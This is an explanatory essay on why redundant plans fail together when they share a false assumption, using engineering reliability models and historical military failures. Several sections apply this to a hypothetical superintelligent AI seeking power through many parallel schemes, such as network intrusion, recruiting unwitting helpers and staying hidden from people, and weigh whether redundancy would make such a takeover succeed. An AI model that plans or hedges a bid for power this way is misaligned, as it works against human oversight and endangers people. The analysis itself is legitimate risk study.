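# Why backup plans fail together when they share one wrong picture of the world

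## What does it mean for every backup plan to share one mistake?

A backup plan is a second way of reaching a goal, kept ready in case the first fails. Engineers who build this idea into machines call it redundancy. A nuclear power station, for example, has several emergency diesel generators so that one can start if another does not. Backups work well against separate mishaps but badly, and sometimes not at all, against a mistake they all share. Reliability engineers have studied this weakness since at least the 1970s. It also matters in a debate over whether an artificial intelligence far cleverer than any human could make a bid for power dependable by preparing many routes to it.

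### Three routes to the airport

A traveller believes her flight leaves at noon. She has missed flights before, so she arranges three ways to get to the airport. She plans to set out at nine and has a ticket for a train that takes an hour and a half. If the railway cancels the train, she will call a taxi, which takes an hour, and if no taxi comes, her neighbour has agreed to drive her. She expects to arrive by about half past ten whichever way she goes.

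The flight leaves at ten, but she misread the booking. She will miss it whether she takes the train, a taxi or the neighbour's car.

A planner's world model is the set of beliefs it uses to predict what its actions will lead to. Hers includes the travel times and the departure time. Most of these beliefs matter to only one route. If she is wrong about whether the neighbour's car will start, she could still catch her flight by another route. But all three routes depend on the departure time, so it is a shared assumption, meaning a belief that must be true for any of several plans to work.

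Her plans can fail in two ways. A flat battery in the neighbour's car is an independent failure, which doesn't change how likely the other plans are to fail. The misread booking causes a common-cause failure, in which several plans fail for the same reason.

Causes other than a mistaken belief can also make backup plans fail together. Heavy snow, for example, would stop both the taxi and the neighbour's car. But the traveller knows that it snows, can check the forecast, and has the train partly because it runs when the roads are closed. She hasn't prepared for having the wrong departure time because it has never occurred to her that she might.

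### What engineers mean by a common cause

The vocabulary comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components, through a shared cause, within the time the plant needs them. An official 1975 reactor safety study used the term "common-mode failure", and people still use the two terms loosely. The 2022 glossary of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, separates them, defining a common-mode failure as the narrower case in which the parts also fail in the same way. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, says that the term has no standard definition, but that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy. *The International Common Cause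 Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that these failures are rare but can seriously reduce the availability of a plant's safety systems.

The broader sense is the useful one for plans, because a single mistake can cause quite different failures. In one case in the NRC document, an emergency generator failed to start in a monthly test because painters had left paint that stuck two rods in its fuel linkage. The NRC traced the fault to the plant's failure to check that equipment still worked after maintenance. That omission could also have disabled the other generator, through paint or some other slip, so the NRC did not consider the fault isolated, even though nobody had recently painted that one. It would have reached the same conclusion even if the second generator had passed a test.

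In engineering, a coupling factor is anything that exposes several parts to the same cause of failure, such as a shared design or maintenance crew. For someone with several plans, the coupling factor is her picture of the world, because a wrong belief in it gets into every plan she bases on it. If the plans then fail in ways that look unrelated, she may blame bad luck each time.

### Bad luck and misjudgment

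Suppose a workshop needs a valve by Friday. The owner can order from two suppliers in case one delivers late, and he can order a spare in case a part is broken. But if he measured the pipe wrongly, none of the valves will fit, even if they all arrive on time and work, because he used the same measurement for every order.

The extra orders protect against chance mishaps because each mishap usually spoils one order, and only a run of bad luck would spoil them all. But the owner took the wrong measurement before he placed the first order, so that one error would have spoiled every order, whether he placed two or twenty.

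A false belief defeats a whole set of plans only when every plan depends on it. A traveller might think the railway cancels one train in a hundred when a new timetable has raised that to one in five. Her error is large and systematic, but her backup plan of taking a taxi still works because it doesn't depend on how often trains are cancelled.

### Different methods and different beliefs

The traveller's three routes use different methods, so they have plenty of tactical diversity, but they have no model diversity, which would require plans that work under different, incompatible beliefs about the world. A seat on the seven o'clock train would have added some, since she could then catch a flight at either ten or noon. A set of plans can have plenty of either kind of diversity and none of the other.

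| What she arranges | The railway cancels her train | The flight leaves at ten | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, taxi or neighbour, all at nine | Catches the flight | Misses it | Misses it |
| Train at seven, nothing else | Misses it | Catches the flight | Misses it |
| Train at seven, taxi at nine as backup | Catches the flight | Catches the flight | Misses it |

Two plans in the last row protect her better than three plans in the first. The forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes the same structure in general terms. Plan X depends on condition A. Plan Y works even if A is false, but depends on condition B. Plan Z works even if A and B are both false, but depends on condition C. If any two of these conditions are false, one plan still works. The post is about protecting people from AI, but the same logic applies to any planner, including an AI planning against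 people. To write plan Y, though, somebody must first suspect that A might be false.

### Many routes to power

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence* (2025), a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that such a system would prefer plans that are more likely to achieve its goals. It would also tend to prefer plans in which other agents make few important decisions, and fast plans over slow ones, because a slow plan leaves more time for something to go wrong.

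A single scheme to buy influence might collapse because a bank freezes a payment or an employee grows suspicious, but an AI could run several schemes at once. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, suggests that an AI could keep several streams of attention going at the same time and share what it learns across them. While one scheme stalled, the AI could be breaking into computer networks, recruiting helpers who did not know whom they were working for, and developing some new technology. A setback in one would leave the others intact. On this argument, people cannot count on bad luck to stop the AI, because it needs only one scheme to succeed.

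The reply grants all of that about luck and turns to the beliefs behind the routes:

1. All the routes come from one world model.
2. That world model may be wrong about something that every route needs.
3. If it is wrong about such a thing, the routes fail together.
4. Adding more routes from the same world model does not help against this error.

Routes that share an assumption will, by definition, all fail if it is false, and adding more routes that need the same assumption doesn't help. The AI can keep reducing the chance of failure through bad luck without changing the chance that the shared assumption is false. But the reply is only that the world model *may* be wrong, which is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. So the dispute is over how likely such an error is, whether it would defeat every route, and whether the AI can hedge against it or find it in time.

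**How likely is the error?** Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) that tiny uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, and they think some important aspects of human behaviour are likely to be unpredictable for similar reasons. These limits support the reply less than they seem to, because the reply needs a planner that is wrong and does not allow for being wrong. A person who knows that nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead has no false belief about it and can pack for rain.

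Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Much of the difference comes from feedback, since forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. A first attempt to seize power would offer little such practice, which is a reason to expect errors. But Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and thinks a more capable mind might find regularities in human behaviour that people miss.

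A shared mistake may ruin one route and spare another. If the flight had left at eleven, the traveller would probably have caught it by taxi, arriving at ten, but not by train, arriving at half past ten. She would still have missed it because she took the train first, but an AI that ran its routes side by side would not have that problem. Similarly, an AI that overrated how easily people are fooled might fail at persuasion but succeed with stolen passwords. Anyone who makes the reply therefore has to point to something that all the routes need. One candidate is the belief that nobody will shut down the computers the AI runs on before it has finished.

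A planner with enough slack might survive errors that it cannot identify. The traveller's seven o'clock train is a hedge, and so is a habit of always leaving two hours early, which would protect her even if she had never thought to doubt the booking. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post similarly notes that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by developing ways to handle whatever comes. With that habit, though, the traveller would lose two hours' sleep before every flight, and an AI trying to stay hidden might find that each extra precaution gave people another chance to notice it.

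**Can it find the error in time?** If the traveller rereads her booking at six in the morning, she can still recover from the mistake by rushing, but at the check-in desk it is too late. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what he thought was a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and oddly quiet. He could not have said what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor fell in as soon as they had left. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. In a slower case from the NRC document, a utility noticed cracks in the flexible couplings of its emergency generators in 1988 but did not take them for a sign of deterioration. Twenty years later, one generator shook so violently during a test that the operators had to shut it down, and inspectors found similar cracks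 in the others.

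## How much protection does a shared assumption take away?

A farmer needs at least one good well before summer. A geological map shows an aquifer, a layer of rock that holds water, under her land, so she hires five crews to drill five wells on the same day. Even if the aquifer is there, each well has an even chance of missing the cracks that carry the water and coming up dry. There is also a one in five chance that the map is wrong and there is no aquifer under the farm, in which case all five wells will be dry.

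Let n be the number of plans, w the chance that the assumption they share is false, and f the chance that any one plan fails when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one plan works follows in three steps:

1. If the assumption is true, and the plans then fail independently of one another, all n of them fail with probability f^n (f multiplied by itself n times). At least one works with probability 1 − f^n.
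2. If the assumption is false, none of them works.
3. The assumption is true with probability 1 − w, so the overall chance that at least one plan works is (1 − w)(1 − f^n).

Adding plans brings f^n closer to zero but does not change w, so the chance of success rises towards 1 − w and never exceeds it. For the farmer, w is 0.2, so no number of wells can give her more than an 80% chance of water.

| Wells | Real chance of water | Her estimate if she treats the wells as independent | Her estimate if she never doubts the map |
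|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 92.2% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Suppose she knows only that 40% of the wells in her district, where everyone drills from similar maps, have struck water. Her estimate for a single well is right. But if she treats five wells as independent, she calculates the chance that all of them fail as 0.6 to the fifth power, or 7.8%, which is too low. Her error grows as she adds wells. With ten, she puts the chance of finding no water at about one in 165, when it is actually one in five.

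*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar loss of protection in a simulated job market. When firms' preferences among applicants were random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When every firm used the same large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to judge applicants, someone who sent 30 was only about twice as likely.

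The farmer's figure of one in five is only an illustration. If w were one in a thousand, the ceiling would be 99.9% and would rarely matter.

### Adding a plan of a different kind

The farmer has money left for one more attempt. A sixth well would raise her chance of water from 77.5% to 78.75%. She could instead buy a rainwater tank, which will hold enough water for the summer only if the spring is wet. Spring is wet 30% of the time, whether or not the map is right. Her five wells all fail 22.5% of the time, and the tank also fails in 70% of those cases, which leaves a 15.75% chance of no water. So the tank raises her chance of water to 84.25%.

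Adding the tank to her five wells raises her chance of getting water more than five times as much as adding a sixth well would, even though the tank works only 30% of the time and a well works 40%. When all five wells fail, the map is wrong in about nine cases out of ten, and in all of those cases a sixth well would also be dry.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the general theory. It extends a model of hardware failures that closely resembles Eckhardt and Lee's model for software. A component's chance of failing varies with its environment. If two components are of the same type, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure chance, plus the variance of that chance across environments. The farmer has two possible environments, one where the map is right and one where it is wrong. A well fails half the time in the first and always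 in the second, which gives an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. Two wells therefore both fail 40% of the time, rather than the 36% she would get by squaring 0.6.

For two components of different types, the covariance of their failure chances replaces the variance. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The tank's failure chance is the same whether or not the map is right, so its covariance with a well's failure chance is zero, and simply multiplying the two chances is correct.

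A backup helps even more if its covariance with the other plans is negative. Suppose the aquifer probably lies under the neighbour's field if the map is wrong. Drilling there might work 20% of the time if the map is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong. Its overall chance of working is 30%, the same as the tank's. Yet adding it to the five wells raises the farmer's chance of water to 92%, because it is most likely to work when all her other plans are useless.

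University applicants face a similar choice. Chade and Smith's standard theory of where to apply treats each application as a separate gamble. *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024) explains that critics object that this theory does not predict "safety schools", the less competitive places to which real students apply as a safety net. The reason is that real admissions decisions are correlated. A student who does badly in an exam is likely to be rejected by every selective university that uses it. In Ali and Shorrer's model, where admission depends on passing each school's threshold, the best set of applications can include safety schools. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), Chade and Smith's method for choosing a set of applications fails when admission depends on a common score that students do not yet know, but Ali and Shorrer found an efficient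 method that works. The parallel with the tank is loose, since a safety school is a less attractive prize rather than a less likely one, but students add it for the same reason. It can work out when everything else has failed together.

### If the false assumption leaves some hope

The 80% ceiling exists only because a wrong map ruins every well. Suppose instead that the land has small pockets of water even without an aquifer, so each well still has a one in ten chance of finding some. Let g be the chance that a plan fails when the assumption is false, here 0.9. If the plans also fail independently of one another in that case, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − w)f^n + w g^n.

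When g is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula, and the second term stays at w no matter how many plans there are. When g is even slightly below 1, the second term shrinks with each added plan, so the ceiling disappears. The table uses the same values of w and f as before.

| Chance that each plan fails if the assumption is false (g) | All five plans fail | All twenty plans fail |
|---|---|---|
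| 100% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| 99% | 21.5% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 5.9% | 0.02% |

This arithmetic supports the view that many routes would make an AI's bid for power dependable. Even if an AI had misjudged people so badly that each of its schemes had only a one in ten chance of working, at least one of twenty schemes would work 87.8% of the time. However, the number of schemes it needs rises steeply as g, the chance that each scheme fails given the misjudgement, approaches 1. If g were 99%, the AI would need about 210 schemes to do as well.

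In real hiring software, a shared judgment has hurt applicants without shutting them out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined the models that one vendor, pymetrics, supplies for screening job applicants. Some applicants faced systemic rejection, meaning they failed everywhere they applied. The researchers then had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through all 495 applicable models, and none failed every one. With enough applications, each of them would therefore have passed at least one screen. Passing a screen only puts an applicant in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take still more applications.

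The figure of 87.8% also assumes that the schemes fail independently once the shared assumption is false, which is generous because a false belief can be slightly or disastrously wrong. Suppose that half the time the AI's misjudgment is fatal to every scheme, and that the other half of the time each scheme fails with probability 0.8. Each scheme's average failure probability is still 0.9, but all twenty now fail together about 51% of the time instead of 12%. The result depends mainly on the chance of an error that defeats every scheme, and the average failure rate of a single scheme doesn't measure that. Littlewood describes an extreme case in which every emergency cooling pump fails in one environment out of ten and every pump works in the rest. A second pump then adds nothing, since the pair fails 10% of the time, as one pump would alone. If the failures were independent, the pair would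 fail 1% of the time.

Both formulas also assume that f and g stay the same however many plans there are. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* lists a similar symmetry assumption in many engineering models: removing some components does not change the others' chances of failing. That is reasonable for wells a good distance apart, but the discovery of one secret scheme may lead investigators to the rest. If so, each new scheme makes the others more likely to fail, and twenty schemes could do worse than ten.

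### The beta factor

Engineers assessing backups seldom have a figure for w. Instead, they usually estimate what share of a component's failures come from a common cause. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, traces it to work by Fleming in 1975. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, dates the first version to 1974 and calls the model the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 uses it.

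The model splits a component's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ from independent causes and βλ from common causes. So β is the fraction of the component's failures that have a common cause, and the model assumes that each of these failures happens to every component in the group at once.

If a pump fails to start once in a hundred attempts and β is 10%, one attempt in a thousand fails from a common cause and nine in a thousand fail from causes peculiar to that pump. The probability that two pumps both fail is then about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, which is roughly once in 925 attempts. The second pump makes failure about nine times less likely. A third lowers the rate to about once in 1,000, and even a hundred pumps could not bring it below that. If the failures were independent, two pumps would fail together once in 10,000 attempts and three once in a million.

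Estimates of β vary widely. Rausand describes a checklist of about forty questions in IEC 61508 that gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a safety action. Littlewood cites older data that range from 7% to 40%. Littlewood also cites an example by Bourne and colleagues, in which a system needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in a thousand demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit falls to about five.

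The farmer's β is a third, since a single well fails 60% of the time and the wrong map accounts for 20 of those 60 percentage points. If she hires better crews and cuts f from 0.5 to 0.1, a single well fails only 28% of the time, but the wrong map now accounts for 71% of the failures. Littlewood raises the possibility that β also rises as a machine's components improve, because work on individual components may leave the common causes untouched. He also gives the opposite view, that the methods which improve components tend to find their common faults too, and says there is little hard evidence on the question. Similarly, whatever makes an AI better at carrying out schemes may or may not make it better at noticing that they rest on a mistake.

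NASA has reason to care about this because every spare part adds weight to a spacecraft. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little if failures are fairly rare and common causes are significant. In *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, he adds that thorough testing and long experience can remove most common causes, but that in new designs they may still account for up to a tenth of the failure probability. A first attempt to seize power would be more like a new design than one with a long record of testing and use.

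Holding some plans in reserve, instead of starting them all at once, protects them from only some shared causes of failure. Jones (2012), in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, shows that a single outside event, such as a power surge, can destroy every unit in use and leave the spares unharmed, but a design defect is in the spares too. A false belief shared by every plan is like a design defect, so a plan held in reserve is no safer from it unless the planner learns from the first failure and changes the plan.

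*How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017) presents a calculation made for NASA, which assumes that one communication line on a spacecraft fails once in 1,000 missions. Two independent lines would fail together only once in a million missions, but with common causes included, both fail about once in 14,300. The gains then shrink quickly, with a third line improving this to once in 24,300 and a fourth to once in 39,700. But they do not stop, which the beta-factor model leaves out, and with eight lines, all eight fail only once in 233,200 missions.

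The gains from adding lines continue because Harden used a more detailed method, with data from nuclear plants, in which a cause that disables both of two lines is much more common than one that disables all of eight. In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables everything, so the later lines would have brought almost no benefit. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the basic model predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with many backups. In the binomial failure rate model, which Stott and colleagues also describe, shocks hit the whole system, but each component then fails only with some probability, which plays the same part as g.

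So the engineering evidence partly supports people who rely on having many routes, because a common cause often leaves at least one of them working. The support is weaker than Harden's figures might suggest, because Harden made up the failure rate for the demonstration, and Stott and colleagues warn that factors drawn from nuclear plants depend on how those plants test their equipment.

### How far can a planner trust its own estimate?

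A careful planner would include w in its calculation and expect no more protection than the formula allows. But it estimates w, and lists what might go wrong, using the same reasoning that may be at fault.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem in scientific estimates of rare catastrophes. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, they split the true probability in two:

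P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The bar means "given that". The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The true risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

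The formula for the farmer's wells has the same structure. If X is the event that every plan fails and A is the event that the shared assumption is true, then P(not A) is w, P(X | A) is f^n, and P(X | not A) is 1 if the error is fatal and g^n if it isn't.

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high probability just as it raises an extremely low one. Suppose an AI calculates that its bid for power has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. If there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in its reasoning, and the bid would fail in half of those cases, the real chance of failure is about 0.5%, five million times what it calculated. But the bid would still succeed 99.5% of the time. A small chance of error therefore refutes a claim of near certainty, but success becomes unlikely only when the chance of error is large. The correction hardly matters for more moderate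 estimates. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a risk rises from 10% to 10.001%.

To estimate how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start from the retraction rate of biomedical papers. By one estimate, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The rate is a weak guide to the reliability of a superintelligence, which might check its work far better than people do but would also be reasoning about something nobody had tried.

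"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a safety argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. A 1999 safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the chance of producing a dangerous particle at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error in the modelling or the arithmetic, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

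The safety case did contain a flaw. It took the Earth's long survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a planner's reasoning is more likely to contain a mistake than to contain one that ruins its plans.

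Doubt of this kind never disappears, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether a larger collider near Geneva might create dangerous black holes. Its first argument is that such black holes would quickly evaporate. If that is wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, and any danger would have become clear long ago from the charged black holes made by cosmic rays. If that is wrong too, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

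A planner could check its own plans with the calculation used for the two pumps. Suppose it has two arguments that its bid will work, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed in one case in 10,000. If a tenth of the flaws come from a belief that both arguments share, both are flawed in about one case in 925.

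## When have several plans failed together because planners misread people?

Governments have sometimes prepared several plans and had most of them fail because each one depended on some group of people behaving as the planners expected. Four cases are well documented: the landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, Israel's defence before the war of October 1973, American planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In each case, a mistaken belief about people caused much of the failure, but not all of it.

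| Case | Parallel efforts and fallbacks | Shared belief | What happened | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1961 | A landing, air drops to insurgents, defectors; retreat to the mountains or the sea | Many Cubans would join a fight against Castro | No uprising; Castro's forces beat the landing force in two days | Cancelled air strikes, divided command, no rescue plan |
| Israel, 1973 | Early warning, regular forces on two fronts, a large reserve | Egypt would not attack yet, and Syria would not attack without Egypt | Both attacked before the reserves were ready | Late mobilisation, unclear orders |
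| Iraq, 2003 | Ministries, police and army would each help to run the country | Iraqi institutions would outlive the government | Police and soldiers went home; looters wrecked ministries | Too few troops; a later order dissolving the army |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Agents, commandos, missile strikes, advances from several directions | The Ukrainian state would freeze and most people would stay passive | Ukraine fought back, and Russia gave up its attempt on Kyiv | Secrecy, poor logistics, weak training |

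### A landing in place of an uprising

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to overthrow Fidel Castro. The agency would organise Cuban exiles politically, broadcast propaganda, build a secret network inside Cuba, and train a small force to lead resistance groups there. *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), a CIA investigation, examines how this programme became an invasion.

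The first plan needed an effective resistance, and for a while the CIA thought it had one. According to an internal CIA history, agents had reported an underground organisation reaching from Havana into every province. By November 1960 it was clear that the underground was ineffective. Castro had received large shipments of Soviet-bloc arms, and his security forces were catching the agency's people. So the CIA began building a strike force instead. Under the final plan, about 1,500 exiles would land, hold out for perhaps a week, and shock Cuba into a revolt.

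The new plan, an invasion by 1,500 soldiers, still depended on a Cuban uprising. American intelligence estimated that Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000, which the invaders could not defeat alone. The supporting efforts also depended on Cubans turning against Castro. The agency planned to drop weapons to scattered insurgents after the landing, hoped that 31 contacts in the army and police would defect, and held arms for 30,000 volunteers. Kirkpatrick concluded that the invasion was meant both to replace an organised resistance that did not exist and to create one.

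According to a later CIA article on the investigation, the planners thought that if the landing failed, the brigade could leave by sea or part of it could become guerrillas in the Escambray Mountains. The guerrilla option had much in common with the plan the agency had already abandoned. It also depended on reaching the mountains, and the planners had moved the landing from nearby Trinidad to Zapata, which had a suitable airfield but was mostly swamp. Few of the soldiers knew anything about guerrilla warfare. The evacuation option failed through neglect, not because of the false belief that ruined the plans for winning. It did not depend on Cuban opinion, and a properly prepared evacuation might have saved the brigade even with no uprising, but Kirkpatrick found no adequate plan for one.

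People who had worked on the project instead blamed President Kennedy's decision, on the evening before the landing, to cancel the next morning's air strikes. Defenders of the plan argued that, because of this, its theory of an uprising never had a fair test. Kirkpatrick answered that Castro had arrested tens of thousands of suspects right after an earlier round of strikes two days before the landing. Those arrests make an uprising look very unlikely, but the cancelled strikes might have helped the brigade hold out longer on the beach. Even then, it would have been waiting in a swamp for unarmed volunteers to get past Castro's army.

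Some officials denied that the plan had counted on an immediate revolt. A CIA history that the National Security Archive has published describes Attorney General Robert Kennedy asking them why the agency had acquired arms for 30,000 men if nobody had expected an uprising. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, thought the discussion had probably been about increased sabotage, and Admiral Burke supported him. The size of the stockpile makes that hard to believe, though different officials may have had different ideas of the plan. Kirkpatrick complained that the agency had failed to put its successive versions into formal papers and leave copies with the President.

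### How one theory explained away the warnings

Israel's regular army was small in 1973, so its defence depended on noticing an attack early enough to call up reserves. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli cabinet set up after the war, found that the Director of Military Intelligence had promised enough warning of any all-out war for an orderly call-up. The armed forces based their defence plans on this promise. They had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold off Egypt and Syria together, without reserves, after a surprise attack.

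So the soldiers on both fronts and the reserves behind them all relied on the warning, which depended on a theory Israeli officers called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and Syria would attack only at the same time as Egypt.

The second part meant that any mistake about Egypt also affected how analysts judged Syria. While they believed that Egypt would wait, they had a reason to discount whatever Syria did. For example, an assessment of 2 October, four days before the war, opened with information that Syria was expected to launch a major attack to take the Golan Heights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. The assessment then reviewed Syria's preparations in detail, but judged that Syria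 was far from believing it could succeed alone because it was too weak, especially in the air.

The intelligence branch thought that Egypt's preparations were for a large exercise, like others Egypt had held, and that Syria's deployment was defensive. Neither idea was foolish, since armies do hold exercises and most exercises do not end in war. But an exercise and an attack produce many of the same signs, so seeing more of those signs does little to show which one is coming.

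Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose an analyst starts with a 90% chance that nothing unusual is happening, a 9% chance of a big exercise and a 1% chance of war. Five signals arrive, such as troop movements and extra radio traffic. Each is four times as likely before an exercise or a war as in a quiet month, and the signals are otherwise independent. Together they are 4^5, or 1,024, times as likely in either of those cases. The possibilities now have these relative weights:

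- quiet: 90 × 1 = 90
- exercise: 9 × 1,024 = 9,216
- war: 1 × 1,024 = 1,024

The chance of war is 1,024 divided by 10,330, or just under 10%. Further signals of the same kind can never take it past 10%, because an exercise remains nine times as likely as a war. A shared assumption limits a set of plans in a similar way. An analyst who had never thought of an exercise, and who began with a 99% chance of quiet and a 1% chance of war, would have put the chance of war at 91% after the same five signals.

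To become more confident that war was coming, an analyst needed evidence that fit war better than an exercise. Some was already visible, since the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were larger than any before them and faced the front in a new way. More might have been available, since the commission found that the intelligence director had other means of collecting information but didn't use them because his confidence in the conception made him too cautious. The conception therefore affected what evidence analysts had as well as how they read it.

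The branch began to lose confidence only on the morning of Friday 5 October, and in its summary that day it still gave war a low probability. At about half past four the next morning, new intelligence led the director to announce that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

The conception explains only part of what went wrong. The commission concluded that the Chief of Staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, on the information he had, and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Even a 10% chance of war is a good reason to call up reserves when defeat could be catastrophic. Even after the final warning, the tanks near the Suez Canal were slow to take up their planned positions, and commanders there received no clear orders.

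### Institutions that did not outlast the government

In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon set up an office under a retired general, Jay Garner, to manage the country after the war. The office prepared for hunger, floods of refugees and burning oil wells, but none of these happened on the scale it feared. For much of the rest, it expected Iraqi civil servants to keep the ministries running, the police to keep order, and soldiers from the old army to help with rebuilding.

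These arrangements used different people for different work, but they all depended on Iraqi institutions surviving the fall of Saddam Hussein's government. When Baghdad fell in April, police officers left their posts, soldiers went home, and looters stripped most of the ministries. The army could not stand in for the police, and the police could not protect the ministries, because all three had collapsed at once.

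With more soldiers, the invading armies might have stopped much of the looting. In May, Garner's successor, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs and formally dissolved the army. Those orders came too late to have caused the first collapse, but they made it much harder to bring the old institutions back. People still disagree about how much of the later violence to blame on the original belief and how much on the orders.

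### Many lines of attack on Ukraine

Russia prepared more parallel efforts in 2022 than the planners in any of the other cases. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the Russian plan from captured orders and Ukrainian military data. The evidence is detailed but comes from one side. Two of the four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and the authors call the report testimony rather than scholarship.

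Missiles and aircraft were to destroy Ukraine's air defences while the special services killed or captured its leaders. Special forces and airborne troops would seize power stations, airfields, the central bank and parliament. Ground forces would advance on Kyiv along both banks of the Dnipro. Others would attack in the east and south, supported by landings along the Black Sea coast. The planners expected to be clearing out the remaining resistance by the tenth day.

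All this relied on a network of agents in the Ukrainian state. According to *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), some agents were supposed to stop answering messages or abandon their posts, which would cut local units off from Kyiv. Others were supposed to urge commanders not to resist, citing the strength of the Russian forces and the need to save lives. Russia needed only enough hesitation for its troops to reach the important places first, not the surrender of the whole state.

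Most of these efforts assumed that the Ukrainian state would fail to act and most people would stay passive. The FSB, the Russian security service in charge of planning the occupation, had surveys showing a politically apathetic population that distrusted its leaders. The military plan was based on the same assumptions, so units drove in columns along the roads with orders to bypass early resistance. The planners thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops. Russian agents had even rented flats in Kyiv for the special forces to work from.

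The surveys may have described peacetime opinion fairly well. Many people in the network didn't know they were working for Russia, and others did it for money. Watling and colleagues give the example of a police officer who sells information to another government department. Before the invasion he risks little. Once he realises he may be guiding tanks into Ukrainian cities, he may want to stop. The invasion changed how people judged the favours Russia asked of them, and a survey taken beforehand could not easily have measured that.

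Each effort's failure also made the others more likely to fail, which is worse than plans merely sharing an assumption. Watling and colleagues think the unreliable network would have mattered much less if Russian troops had taken their first objectives, since more people would have collaborated with an army already in control. But the troops had counted on disorder that the agents did not produce. As the advance stalled, many agents broke contact or waited, which left the troops with even less help.

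Other causes contributed to Russia's failures in Ukraine. Secrecy helped Russia surprise Ukraine, but it also meant that units received their orders only hours before crossing the border. The air force lacked the training and equipment to keep Ukraine's air defences suppressed, which had little to do with any belief about Ukrainian society. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists logistical problems and low combat readiness among the causes. A 2022 commentary from CNAS, another American think tank, notes that the plan departed from Russia's own doctrine and from basic principles such as having a single commander. But some of these faults stem from the same belief about Ukrainian society, because an army that expects a short and mostly unopposed advance has less reason to bring supplies for a long war.

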